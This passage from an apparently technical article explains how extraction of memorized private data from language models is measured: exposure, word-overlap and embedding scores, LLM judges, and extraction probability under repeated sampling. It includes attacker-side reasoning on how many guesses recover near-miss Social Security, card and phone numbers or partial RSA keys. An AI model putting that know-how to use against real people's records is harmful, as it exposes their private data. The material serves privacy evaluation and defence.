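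A Social Security Administration spokesman called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration" and said the agency was already planning to assign numbers at random, according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*. Random assignment makes new numbers unpredictable but does little to protect people who already have a number.

### Phone numbers, passwords and cryptographic keys

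Social Security numbers have no check digit, and neither do phone numbers or passwords. The same counting gives these results, where the wrong characters are at unknown places and the password is a random string of the 95 characters on a US keyboard:

| Secret | One wrong character | Two wrong characters | Last four missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-digit card number | 16 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Social Security number | 81 | 2,916 | 10,000 |
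| Seven-digit phone number | 63 | 1,701 | 10,000 |
| Random 12-character password | 1,128 | 583,176 | 81 million |

A card number is the longest of these secrets and the easiest to correct if it is extracted with errors, so it is an odd standard example of data that an attacker needs exactly.

The table assumes that every mistake is equally likely, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. When the model gives Marta Ellison's number as 555-0124, an attacker might suspect that two neighbouring digits have been swapped. Only four other numbers are one such swap away, and one of them is hers. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), a study of models that fill gaps in a text, reports that counting near misses raises the share of phone numbers recovered from the Enron emails by 12.4 percentage points and the share of email addresses by 6.8 points. The paper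 argues that a copy with a few wrong tokens is often enough for an attacker to start working through the possibilities.

For a random password, the number of guesses an attacker can make matters most. A list of 1,128 candidates is far too long for a login page that locks after five attempts, but a program can easily check them all against a stolen password file. Passwords that people make up are easier to correct. If a model outputs "Margate1978!" and that fails, "Margate1987!" is an obvious next guess, even though the table gives 583,176 candidates for two wrong characters.

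#### RSA private keys

An attacker can sometimes rebuild a cryptographic key from part of it, even though the key is long and random and a single wrong bit stops it working. *An attack on RSA given a small fraction of the private key* (Boneh, Durfee and Frankel, 1998) showed that a quarter of the bits can be enough to recover a private key for RSA, a widely used encryption system.

Heninger and Shacham, in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits* (2009), studied keys with bits missing at random, as when an attacker reads a key from a computer's memory chips after some of the contents have decayed. Software usually stores an RSA private key as a set of related numbers. Five of them are secret, and any one of the five is enough to work out the others. Heninger and Shacham could recover the whole key from a random 27% of the bits of all five numbers, 42% of the bits of three, or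 57% of the bits of two.

Their method starts at the last bit of each number and works towards the first. Four equations connect the five numbers, so at each step there are only two possible combinations for the next bits, and the bits the attacker already knows eliminate many of the wrong combinations. The list of candidates stays short if the attacker knows more than 27% of the bits, but below that it grows exponentially with the length of the key. At about that threshold, the method recovered a 2048-bit key in under a second. It requires the exponent, a number in the public half of the key, to be small, which was true of every certificate in a survey they cite of frequently used servers.

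The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Heninger and Shacham's attacker knows which bits are reliable, whereas a faulty model output has wrong characters at unknown places. *Correcting Errors in RSA Private Keys* (2010) points out that their way of eliminating candidates doesn't simply transfer to errors at unknown positions. Partial recovery works because the stored key contains the same information several times, which lets an attacker rule out wrong candidates. The same reasoning applies to a card number, which has a check digit, but not to a random password, which has no redundancy.

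### Exposure

All the counts so far treat the remaining candidates as equally likely. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can do better by trying the candidates from most to least probable.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this idea into a measure called exposure. They add a made-up secret, known as a canary, to the training data. After training, they rank all the values that the secret could have had, from most to least probable under the model. Then:

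exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Suppose a code has 1,024 possible values. If the model ranks the true value first, the code's exposure is 10. If the true value comes eighth, the exposure is 7, and if it comes 512th, in the middle of the list, the exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a canary the model hasn't memorized has an expected exposure of about 1.44.

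In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the canary "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. The trained model ranked the true number first out of a billion possible numbers. The next two, 281265117 and 281265011, each had one wrong digit, and the others near the top were also slight variations. The model gave the true number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, so an attacker who had one of these near misses could have used the model's probabilities to correct it.

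Greedy decoding would have missed the canary, because the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. To find such secrets, Carlini and colleagues used a search that builds numbers digit by digit, extending the most probable partial number first. In a test with a nine-digit canary, it needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. A high exposure therefore doesn't mean the model is likely to output the secret when prompted.

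#### Real secrets in the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues also tested secrets they hadn't planted, using emails between employees of the energy company Enron. A US regulator had released several hundred thousand of these emails during an investigation, and some contain card numbers and Social Security numbers. The researchers trained a separate small model on the emails of each employee who had sent at least one such secret. They measured the exposure of ten secrets, and their search extracted three of them.

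The formula also works backwards. Dividing the number of possible values by 2 to the power of the exposure gives the rank, which is the number of guesses that an attacker would need. The last column below applies this to the seven secrets that the search didn't extract, with 10¹⁶ possible card numbers and 10⁹ possible Social Security numbers:

| Secret | Exposure | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | 52 | extracted |
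| Card number | 48 | extracted |
| Card number | 36 | about 146,000 |
| Card number | 29 | about 19 million |
| Social Security number | 32 | extracted |
| Social Security number | 22 | about 240 |
| Social Security number | 16 | about 15,000 |
| Social Security number | 13 | about 120,000 |
| Social Security number | 13 | about 120,000 |
| Social Security number | 10 | about 980,000 |

The guesses are rough because the exposures are rounded estimates. One exposure, 32, is higher than the maximum of about 30 for a nine-digit number because the researchers extrapolated from a fitted curve. Leaving out card numbers that fail the Luhn check would shorten those lists by up to a factor of ten.

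All-or-nothing scoring puts the Social Security number that takes about 240 guesses in the same category as the one that takes nearly a million. Exposure separates them, but it can mislead when used to compare different kinds of secrets. The card number with an exposure of 29 looks more at risk than the Social Security number with an exposure of 22, yet it would take about 19 million guesses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to detect memorization too weak to show up in a model's output, and notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates.

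Carlini and colleagues planted canaries containing three random words in the training data of Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. If the vocabulary had 20,000 words, there would be 8 trillion possible combinations, and an exposure of 10 would leave nearly 8 billion guesses, compared with under a million for a Social Security number.

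A high rank is good evidence that a model memorized a canary, because canaries are random, but it is weaker evidence for real secrets. The Social Security numbers in the emails followed the old assignment scheme, and a model could have learned which opening digits were common among one employee's contacts. That would raise a number's exposure and help an attacker even if the model had not memorized the number.

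### Choosing between a match and a count

Exact-match scoring suits a secret with no internal structure when the attacker has very few guesses, such as a random password for an account that locks after a few failed attempts.

Measuring the risk to card numbers, Social Security numbers and phone numbers requires counting the remaining candidates, because an extraction with a few mistakes can leave few enough for an attacker to try them all. The same is true of RSA keys, though the counting is harder when the attacker doesn't know which bits are wrong. In each case, the count is meaningful only when compared with the number of guesses the attacker can make and check.

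The exact rate counts only the secrets that an attacker would find on the first guess. An evaluation could also report the share found within a larger number of guesses. Of the ten Enron secrets, an attacker would find three on the first guess, four within 1,000 guesses and eight within 250,000.

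## When is a partial or reworded copy enough?

A card number has only one correct form, but a model can reveal that someone has HIV in many different wordings. Ozdayi and colleagues suggested using the fractional extraction rate when an attacker cares about the meaning of a passage, because a person can often infer it even if a few tokens are wrong.

Readers can correct many errors in a copy, such as "befour" in "she prefers calls befour noon", but only where the rest of the sentence makes the right word predictable. Predictable words seldom contain anything private. If the context gave away a diagnosis, an attacker wouldn't need the model to supply it. A high fractional rate therefore doesn't show on its own that the meaning survived, because it doesn't record whether the errors fell on predictable words.

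The argument also assumes that only a few tokens are wrong. In the suffixes that GPT-Neo 1.3B got wrong, about two-thirds of the tokens didn't match, which is often too many for a reader to repair.

### One diagnosis in three versions

Suppose that a prefix names Marta Ellison and that the true suffix, again invented, is "She tested positive for HIV at the clinic in March". Counting each word as one token, here are three things a model might write instead:

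| Model's output | Correct positions | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| She tested positive for HIV at a clinic during March | 8 of 10 | the true diagnosis |
| She tested negative for HIV at the clinic in March | 9 of 10 | a false diagnosis |
| A clinic test in March showed that Ellison has HIV | 0 of 10 | the true diagnosis |

The argument is about cases like the output with "a" and "during", where two small words are wrong but nobody would misunderstand the sentence.

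The output with "negative" gets the highest score but gives the wrong test result. It reveals that Ellison took an HIV test, which she may have wanted to keep private, but an attacker still can't tell whether the result was positive or negative. A check digit can expose a wrong card number, but this sentence contains no sign of the error.

The exact-match rate counts all three outputs as failed extractions, so it misses two disclosures. The fractional rate gives the outputs different scores, but it ranks the false statement highest and gives the lowest score, zero, to the paraphrase, which reveals all of the information.

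### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Researchers who want a more forgiving measure often borrow one from machine translation or summarization. BLEU, a standard score for translations, compares short runs of words. For each length from one to four words, the tester computes the share of runs in the output that also occur in the true text. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the output is too short:

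BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In the output with "negative", 9 of the 10 single words match, as do 7 of the 9 pairs, 5 of the 8 triples and 4 of the 7 runs of four. The product of these shares is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71.

ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the true text gives recall, and dividing by the length of the output gives precision. Testers report either of these or a combination of the two. All the sentences here have ten words, so the choice makes no difference:

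| Model's output | Fractional score | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a clinic during March" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| "tested negative" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both measures can handle inserted words. For example, the answer with "still" in front of Ellison's phone number has a ROUGE-L recall of 100%. But they don't measure whether the meaning is preserved. They give every word the same weight, so the false diagnosis still ranks first, and the paraphrase scores 0.30 because it shares the words "clinic", "in" and "March".

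Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used BLEU to argue that exact matching misses a lot of copying. They built a filter that stopped a model from repeating ten-token runs common in its training data, but the model still produced close copies, for example by writing "&" in place of "and". They then repeated the prefix test of Carlini and colleagues without the filter, counting a suffix as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. In the most extreme case, this count was twice the exact-match count.

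They chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples, and they warned that it might count too many outputs as copies or too few. The Ellison sentences show both problems. If one word in the middle of a 50-token suffix changes from "positive" to "negative", BLEU is still about 0.95, far above the threshold. A thorough paraphrase will score close to zero, however long it is.

Word overlap can work well when answers are short and the model is unlikely to rephrase them. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested models trained to forget certain facts, and scored 1,280 responses with both ROUGE-L and a language model that rated how much each response leaked. The two scores had a correlation of 0.924. Only 27 responses were rated as substantial leaks (above 0.6) but had low ROUGE-L scores (below 0.4). This check can find reworded leaks, but not false answers that scored well on ROUGE-L.

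### Embedding similarity

Developers train an embedding model to convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. To compare two texts, a tester treats each list as an arrow and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A paraphrase can score highly even if it shares no words with the original.

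Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used embeddings to look for copied training examples in the output of OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developers published its training data. They looked for examples used late in training to teach the model skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. The stage they studied had 939,000 of these. They prompted the model with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, and no text from the training data. Developers introduce these markers late in training, so a model tends to follow them with text resembling its late training examples.

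In one study, researchers used edit similarity to find the closest training example to each of 100,000 model outputs. This score is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Hardly any outputs reached 0.9, the score required for a match. The researchers then generated a million outputs, compared them with training examples using Google's gemini-embedding-001 model, and counted those scoring above 0.95 as memorized. This method found far more copying. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

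Barbero and colleagues give an example in which a model reproduced a multiple-choice question from its training data that asks for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The correct answer (5184) and the working were also the same, but all four wrong answers had different numbers. The researchers argue that any reasonable person would call this memorization. The two versions have an embedding similarity of 0.986 but an edit similarity of only 0.699.

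They have a good case for counting reworded copies, because they were concerned about the value of proprietary training data, not personal privacy, and a competitor could train on either version of the question to much the same effect. They tested this by training a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 extracted and filtered examples. On most benchmarks it came close to a model trained on the original data, but it scored 0.50 on following instructions, compared with 0.66 for the other model.

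The same measure would be a poor test for card numbers. A question can score 0.986 with four of its five answer options changed, so an email with one wrong digit in a card number would very probably pass the 0.95 threshold. Barbero and colleagues mention card numbers as a case where exact or very close matches matter.

The threshold was set by hand after reading examples at various scores. Even loosely related texts can score highly on this scale, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the content is the same. The outputs' best-match scores still averaged 0.857 when the prompt was only an end-of-text marker, compared with 0.892 when it included the chat marker. With scores so close together, a slightly different threshold could considerably change the number of outputs counted as copies.

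#### Numbers and negation

Embeddings are particularly unreliable for numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models scored the right answer as more similar to the question in 54% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50%. This test is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the model must also represent which of them is over 15, and the study didn't include the model that Barbero and colleagues used. The results still give little reason to rely on an embedding score to check whether a phone number was copied correctly.

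Embedding scores can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 for two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one has "may very well be" where the other has "may be". Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98, when it should have lowered it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness "negation blindness" and reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test for it. An embedding score might therefore detect the paraphrase of Ellison's diagnosis, which the word-based measures miss, but also rate the false one as a full match.

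A similarity score also can't separate leaked information from legitimate similarity, as *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) cautions. The paper tried to suppress memorized text in Pythia-2.8B by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. A mild adjustment reduced exact copying, but the share of outputs that were similar without being exact rose from 0.307 to 0.356. Some of that rise may be only a change of category, since an exact copy with one word changed would now count as similar.

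### Checking for a named fact

The most direct method is to write down the private fact in advance and check whether the output discloses it. In the Ellison example, the fact is that she has HIV, which the first and third outputs state and the second does not. A program can check for a phone number by searching for the digits, but checking for a diagnosis takes a person or, more often, another language model acting as a judge.

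Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured both copied text and disclosed diagnoses. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes from family doctors, with the patients' names left in. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, using prompts that represented attackers who knew different amounts. A judge checked for six sensitive items: HIV, abortion, depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

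An attacker who knew only public details, such as a patient's age, job and marital status, recovered very little. On average, 4.8% of the tokens in a generated note were part of a sequence of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's records. The model's statements about diagnoses were barely better than chance.

By contrast, when the prompt contained details someone might see on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes included copied text. These notes distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from those who didn't with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

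Copying and disclosure didn't always rise together. When the prompt also included the opening sections of the patient's latest note, the copied share reached its maximum of 85.6%, but the score for HIV fell to 0.75. (The patients weren't quite the same, because the researchers left out anyone whose prompt already revealed the diagnosis.)

Much of the copied text was also harmless, though a measure of verbatim overlap counts all of it as leakage. When the prompt was the appointment details, 36% of copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Other patients' notes also contained 45% of the copied passages.

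An exact suffix test could also have missed some of the copying. Notes with copied text drew on an average of 2.8 different notes from the patient's history, and 28.7% of the copied passages combined text from more than one note. A test for one particular suffix would count the output as a failure as soon as the model switched to a different note, even if every word was true.

The diagnosis scores have limits too. They leave out generated notes that never mention the diagnosis, and on average across all the prompts, only about a third of the notes mentioned HIV. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with about 1% of those in the training data. When the prompt included the appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient. But if only 1% of patients had HIV and a model wrongly attributed it to 1% of the others, about half of its HIV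 attributions would be wrong, or more if it missed some real cases.

#### Scoring a whole document

A tester may want to know what share of a medical record's facts a copy reveals. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured this share for datasets from which software had removed personal details before release. The paper didn't study extraction from trained models, but the same scoring would work there.

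Their method first has a language model split the original record into single claims, such as "the patient smokes". The attacker knows three of these claims, in different words, and uses them to find the matching record in the cleaned dataset. A language model then rates, on a three-point scale, how well that record supports each original claim. It rates each claim five times, and the method keeps the most common rating.

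They applied it to patient profiles from medical exam questions after Microsoft's Azure tool had removed names, dates and other identifiers. By this measure, 74% of the information was still available. The tool isn't designed to remove symptoms or test results, so this is unsurprising, but someone who recognized the patient would learn most of the record. In a version of the test based on ROUGE-L, the figure was only 27%.

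Most of the original gap between ROUGE-L and the claim-by-claim score for the Azure tool came from the search for the matching record. That ROUGE-L version also used word overlap for the search, and it gave only 29% even for records that nobody had altered. With a better search method, the ROUGE-L figure for the Azure tool rose to 66%, close to the claim-by-claim score of 74%. Word overlap was most misleading where the wording had changed: for records that GPT-4o had both cleaned and paraphrased, ROUGE-L still gave only 34%, compared with 67% for the claim-by-claim score.

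Xin and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the patient profiles and had it write new ones, a common way to produce data meant to be safe to share. The new profiles contained 48% of the original information by the claim-by-claim measure.

### Errors by the judge

All these fact-level results depend on the judge, and judges can be badly wrong. Ronaghi and colleagues had a person label 300 of the generated notes without seeing the verdicts of their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge missed no disclosures, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false. In most of these, it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone, as it would if it took "trouble sleeping" to mean that the patient had depression. The researchers then checked all 1,084 symptom-only verdicts on generated notes by hand and overturned 890. Their published scores use the corrected labels.

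Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, tested whether a reader could still infer sensitive details from a user's prompt after software had replaced them with placeholders or vaguer wording. According to both a judge and a word-overlap score, the facts were largely intact. One of the researchers then labelled 102 items without knowing the judge's verdicts. By these labels, the share of facts a reader could infer fell from 100% to between 24% and 53%, depending on the method. The judge's agreement with the human labels was little better than chance. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.25 for word overlap, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

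Other judges have done much better. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants keep private information to themselves in group conversations, reports kappas of 0.87 to 0.92 between its judge and a human on 103 samples. Xin and colleagues rated 580 claims by hand and found that their language model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95 or 0.92 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.81 for ROUGE-L. Part of the difference may be that it is easier to decide whether a sentence states a private detail than whether a reader could infer it from what remains. A judge that performs well in one study therefore needs a new check against human labels before anyone relies on it in another.

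People don't always agree on what counts as a disclosure. "Ellison has a long-term condition" reveals less than "Ellison has HIV", but it still reveals something. *Contextual Candour* (2026) counts a leak only when a response keeps specific facts "beyond safe abstraction", and argues that neither string matching nor embeddings can reliably make that distinction. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) grades outputs by how much detail they disclose. Its two judges chose the same grade for 82.7% of almost 224,000 outputs, and the human annotators' grades also varied. Measuring leaks by facts instead of similarity scores still requires a threshold for how specific a statement must be to count.

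### True statements without memorization

A model can also state a private fact correctly without having memorized it. It is very unlikely to produce 50 particular tokens by luck, but it will often be right if it writes that a 75-year-old man takes tablets for his blood pressure. A looser standard for a match will count more of these guesses as leaks. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledged that their broader definition blurs the line between memorizing personal information and knowing common facts. They still considered exact matching useful as an efficient test for "obvious and undeniable memorization".

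Xin and colleagues estimated how much an attacker could infer without the cleaned dataset. The three claims the attacker already had supported 20% of the information in the medical profiles and 35% in a collection of chatbot conversations. Some of the 74% that the Azure tool left behind was therefore information the attacker already had or could have worked out.

Ronaghi and colleagues tried to rule out such guesses. When a prompt listed a patient's medication, they removed any drug associated with the diagnosis they were testing for. They also ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data. When the prompts included appointment details, the average score across the six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. When they included only public details, there was no difference. So when the model named the right diagnosis from a patient's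 age and job, it was probably relying on general patterns rather than that patient's notes.

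## How does the exact rate change when the attacker can try many times?

An attacker who samples from a model repeatedly can extract passages that greedy decoding misses. Under greedy decoding, a single token can decide whether a passage counts as extracted. Hayes and colleagues show a 50-token suffix in which the true token was the model's first choice at every position except the 15th, where it was the second choice. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and the rest of the output diverged from the suffix, so the exact rate counts the passage as not extracted. But each sampled output has a 35% chance of matching the whole suffix, so an attacker would need about three tries on average.

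The token that greedy decoding gets wrong may be the important one. In another of their examples, Pythia-12B continues an article about a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Olympics. Greedy decoding gives the year as 1984. Sampling produces the true 50 tokens, including the right year, about 9% of the time.

### Extraction probability

The extraction probability of a passage, q, is the chance that a model given the prefix generates exactly the target suffix in one sample. It is the product of the suffix's token probabilities after the decoding method has adjusted them.

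A tester can compute q without generating anything, because one pass of the model over the true prefix and suffix gives the probability of every true token. Under top-k sampling, q is zero if any true token isn't among the k most probable at its position. The pass takes no more computation than generating one greedy output, and it also gives q for other ways of splitting the passage into prefix and suffix.

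Supplying the true text at each step does not distort the exact rate, although it does distort the token-by-token scores used in unlearning research. A sampled output matches the whole suffix only if every token is right, so the model generated each token of a successful output after exactly the true text.

Suppose that the suffix of the Ellison email, "555-0142, and she prefers calls before noon", has ten tokens. For the last four digits of the phone number, the model gives "0124" a probability of 0.5 and "0142" a probability of 0.4. It gives each of the other nine true tokens 0.95. Greedy decoding then produces the wrong number every time, but the extraction probability is 0.4 × 0.95⁹, or about 25%. (An attacker who only wants the number doesn't care what comes after it, which raises the chance to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4, or 36%.)

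### The chance of at least one success

One sample misses the target with probability 1 − q. If the samples are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the Ellison example, the chance of getting the whole suffix is about 77% after five samples and 95% after ten.

The formula also gives the number of samples needed for a chosen chance of success. When q is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/q samples, as Cooper and colleagues point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*.

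| Extraction probability | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 6.9 million | about 30 million |

Researchers assume very different query budgets. *Leak It* takes 32 samples per document, which will find an identifier with a 10% extraction probability almost every time, but one with a 1% probability only 28% of the time. A patient attacker would therefore probably find more leaks than the study did. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) counts a 32-token suffix as exposed if its extraction probability is above about 1 in 9 million, and calls one to ten million attempts a realistic budget for an automated attack. At that threshold, an even chance of extracting a single passage takes about 6 million samples, or some 200 million generated tokens. Someone running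 a downloaded model might manage that, but a rate limit could easily prevent it on a hosted model. Cooper and colleagues also discuss a case that would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples, more than anyone could generate.

### Results on the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that at least one of n samples includes the true suffix is at least p. The extraction rate is then the share of test passages that meet this condition, and anyone reporting it has to state both n and p.

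They tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix for each passage. They used top-k sampling with k set to 40 and a temperature of 1. The decoding method divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. High temperatures make the probabilities more equal, temperatures near zero approach greedy decoding, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

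With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes. The number of samples it takes to beat that figure depends on how certain the attacker wants to be:

| Required chance of success (p) | Samples per prefix (n) to exceed the greedy rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 90% | 58 |
| 99.9% | 170 |

All four rows are nearly equivalent under the formula above, and each implies that roughly 1.3% of the suffixes have an extraction probability of 4% or more.

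With fewer samples than this, the greedy rate is higher. If a model gives each of 50 true tokens a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding always produces the suffix, but only 8% of sampled outputs match it. The usual exact rate can therefore overstate what an attacker would extract with one sample, even though it understates what they would extract with many.

The highest rates in the study are 9.04% for Pythia 2.8B and 16.07% for Pythia 12B, far above the greedy rates (3.07% for Pythia 12B). Each is the ceiling that the rate reaches for any p below 1 once n is large enough. The ceiling equals the share of suffixes with an extraction probability above zero, which are those whose 50 tokens are all among the model's top 40 at their positions. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes have at least one token outside the top 40, so top-40 sampling cannot produce them.

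The 9.04% is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker would get. It includes suffixes so improbable that nobody would ever see them, and it depends on the choice of k. If the model sampled from its whole vocabulary, every suffix would have some tiny probability and the ceiling would be 100%. It is more informative to compare the greedy rate with the rate at a stated number of samples, as the table does.

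The best k also depends on the number of tries. With one sample and a required chance of 10%, k = 2 gave a rate of about 1.5%, while k = 40 gave less than the 1.3% from greedy decoding. With more samples, k = 40 gave a higher rate than k = 2 because it can reach lower-ranked tokens.

Allowing more tries can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on these emails, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every n that Hayes and colleagues plotted. A developer who relied on greedy decoding would have misjudged which model leaks more.

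Hayes and colleagues checked whether repeated sampling would eventually produce any text by running the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset, which they used as unseen text. The rate stayed below 1% even for very large n, so most of the extractions they counted on the Enron emails probably reflect memorization.

### The most exposed passage

An extraction rate describes a whole test set, but a company may want a guarantee that covers every passage in it. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) propose such a guarantee, (l, b)-inextractability, in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. A model's interface has this property if extracting any protected run of at least l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average.

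An attacker needs 1/q samples on average to get a passage with extraction probability q, so b depends only on the passage that is easiest to extract:

b = −log₂(largest q among the protected passages)

If the most exposed passage has an extraction probability of 1 in 1,024, b is 10. Each increase of 1 in b doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs on average, just as adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the number of guesses needed to find it.

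Hayes and colleagues compute q for one decoding method at a time. Liu and colleagues use the rank of each true token in the model's list of probabilities to derive a limit that holds for any k and temperature the attacker chooses.

#### The rank bound

Suppose the true token is the r-th most probable at its position. If k is smaller than r, top-k sampling removes the token, so its probability is zero. If k is at least r, top-k sampling keeps the true token and the r − 1 tokens ranked above it. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between tokens but not their order, so each of those r − 1 tokens remains at least as probable as the true one. Since the probabilities of these r tokens can't add up to more than 1, the true token's probability is at most 1/r.

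An attacker can get as close to 1/r as they like by setting k to r and the temperature very high, which makes the r surviving tokens almost equally likely. (The proof in the paper's appendix has the temperature going to zero. That would give nearly all the probability to the top token, and the main text correctly has it high.)

Multiplying the limits for all the tokens gives a limit for a suffix of T tokens:

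q ≤ 1 / (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)

If 46 tokens of a 50-token suffix are the model's first choice and the other four rank 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 100th, the bound is 1/(2 × 3 × 5 × 100), or 1 in 3,000. An attacker would need at least 3,000 queries on average, and b would be about 11.6. Greedy decoding would miss this suffix, and sampling from the top 40 could never produce it. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of such tokens when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on web pages from the Pile. The share of 50-token passages extracted by sampling from the top 40 levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 samples.

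The attacker reaches the bound only by tuning the settings separately at each position, with k = 1 where the true token ranks first, k = 2 where it ranks second, and so on. This requires knowing the true token's rank in advance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic attacker wouldn't. In the Ellison example, nine tokens rank first and one ranks second, so the bound is 1/2. But if the attacker uses k = 2 and a very high temperature throughout, each of the ten tokens has a 1 in 2 chance of being chosen, and the probability of extracting the whole sequence falls to 1 in 1,024, compared with 25% under the model's own probabilities.

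An attack can thus take far more than 2ᵇ attempts. It could also take fewer if some other prompt worked better than the true preceding text. Liu and colleagues found that prompts optimized over many queries barely improved on that text, but this experimental result doesn't rule out a better prompt. Attackers also have less control over some services than the bound assumes. In the paper's comparison, Google's Gemini let users adjust the decoding and see the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 allowed neither.

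### Worst case and average

If greedy decoding extracts even one protected passage, b is zero, because an attacker can choose greedy decoding and succeed with one query. Greedy decoding extracts 1.3% of the Enron passages from Pythia 2.8B, so b is zero there. It would still be zero if a defence cut that rate to 0.01%, or one passage in 10,000.

An average extraction probability does not show how risk is distributed across records, which affects how many an attacker can extract with repeated attempts. Suppose two models each hold the records of 1,000 people. Model C has an extraction probability of 1% for every record, while model D has a probability of 100% for ten records and zero for the rest. Both average 1%, and an attacker who samples once per record can expect to get ten records from either. With 300 samples per record, the attacker gets about 950 records from model C but still only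 ten from model D. Yet the worst-case measure, b, is 6.6 for model C and zero for model D. By this measure model D is more dangerous, which is correct for the ten people whose records it exposes.

Reporting the share of passages that can be extracted within several different numbers of queries avoids having to choose. Liu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of books. Within 2³² queries, or about 4 billion, 20% of the passages were extractable. For a version further trained to follow instructions and avoid repeating its training data, the share was 0.4%. b alone would not show this large improvement if a single passage remained easy to extract.

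An average leak rate can also hide differences between kinds of documents. In *Leak It*, the rate was 35.8% when the text before the identifier was code, markup or configuration, and 12.1% when it was prose. At those rates, an email address in a software repository is about three times as likely to leak as one in a letter.

A guarantee for each passage is also weaker against an attacker who will accept any of them. With M protected passages, b can fall by as much as log₂ M, which is about 20 for a million passages. So if each passage is guaranteed to take a billion queries to extract (b = 30), an attacker who will accept any passage might need only about a thousand.

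### Recognizing the right output

All these measures count a success as soon as the true suffix appears among the outputs, but an attacker may not know which output is right. Che and colleagues account for this by defining extraction so that the attacker can query the model without limit but must then submit at most m guesses, and succeeds if one of them is the secret. Repeated sampling is the special case where the attacker submits every output. A hundred samples can therefore mean a hundred guesses, and a fair test compares the result with what a hundred guesses would achieve without the model.

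For a phone number or card number, the attacker may be able to check every guess. Otherwise they have to pick one, and the natural choice is the output the model considers most probable. An attacker who sees only text can pick the most frequent output. Neither method works in the Ellison example, where the wrong number is more probable than the right one. Choosing the most probable output would work for the suffix where greedy decoding chose the wrong 15th token, because the true suffix was still the most probable complete output.

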